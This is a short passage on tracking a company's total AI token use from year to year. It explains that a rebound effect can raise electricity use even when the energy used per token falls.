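The company should also track total use from year to year. If energy per token halves but employees use three times as many tokens, electricity use rises by half even though each task looks twice as efficient. The increase may be a rebound effect, or the company may have grown or found better uses for the tools. In either case, managers could see from total use, but not from energy per task, that efficiency alone is not lowering their emissions.
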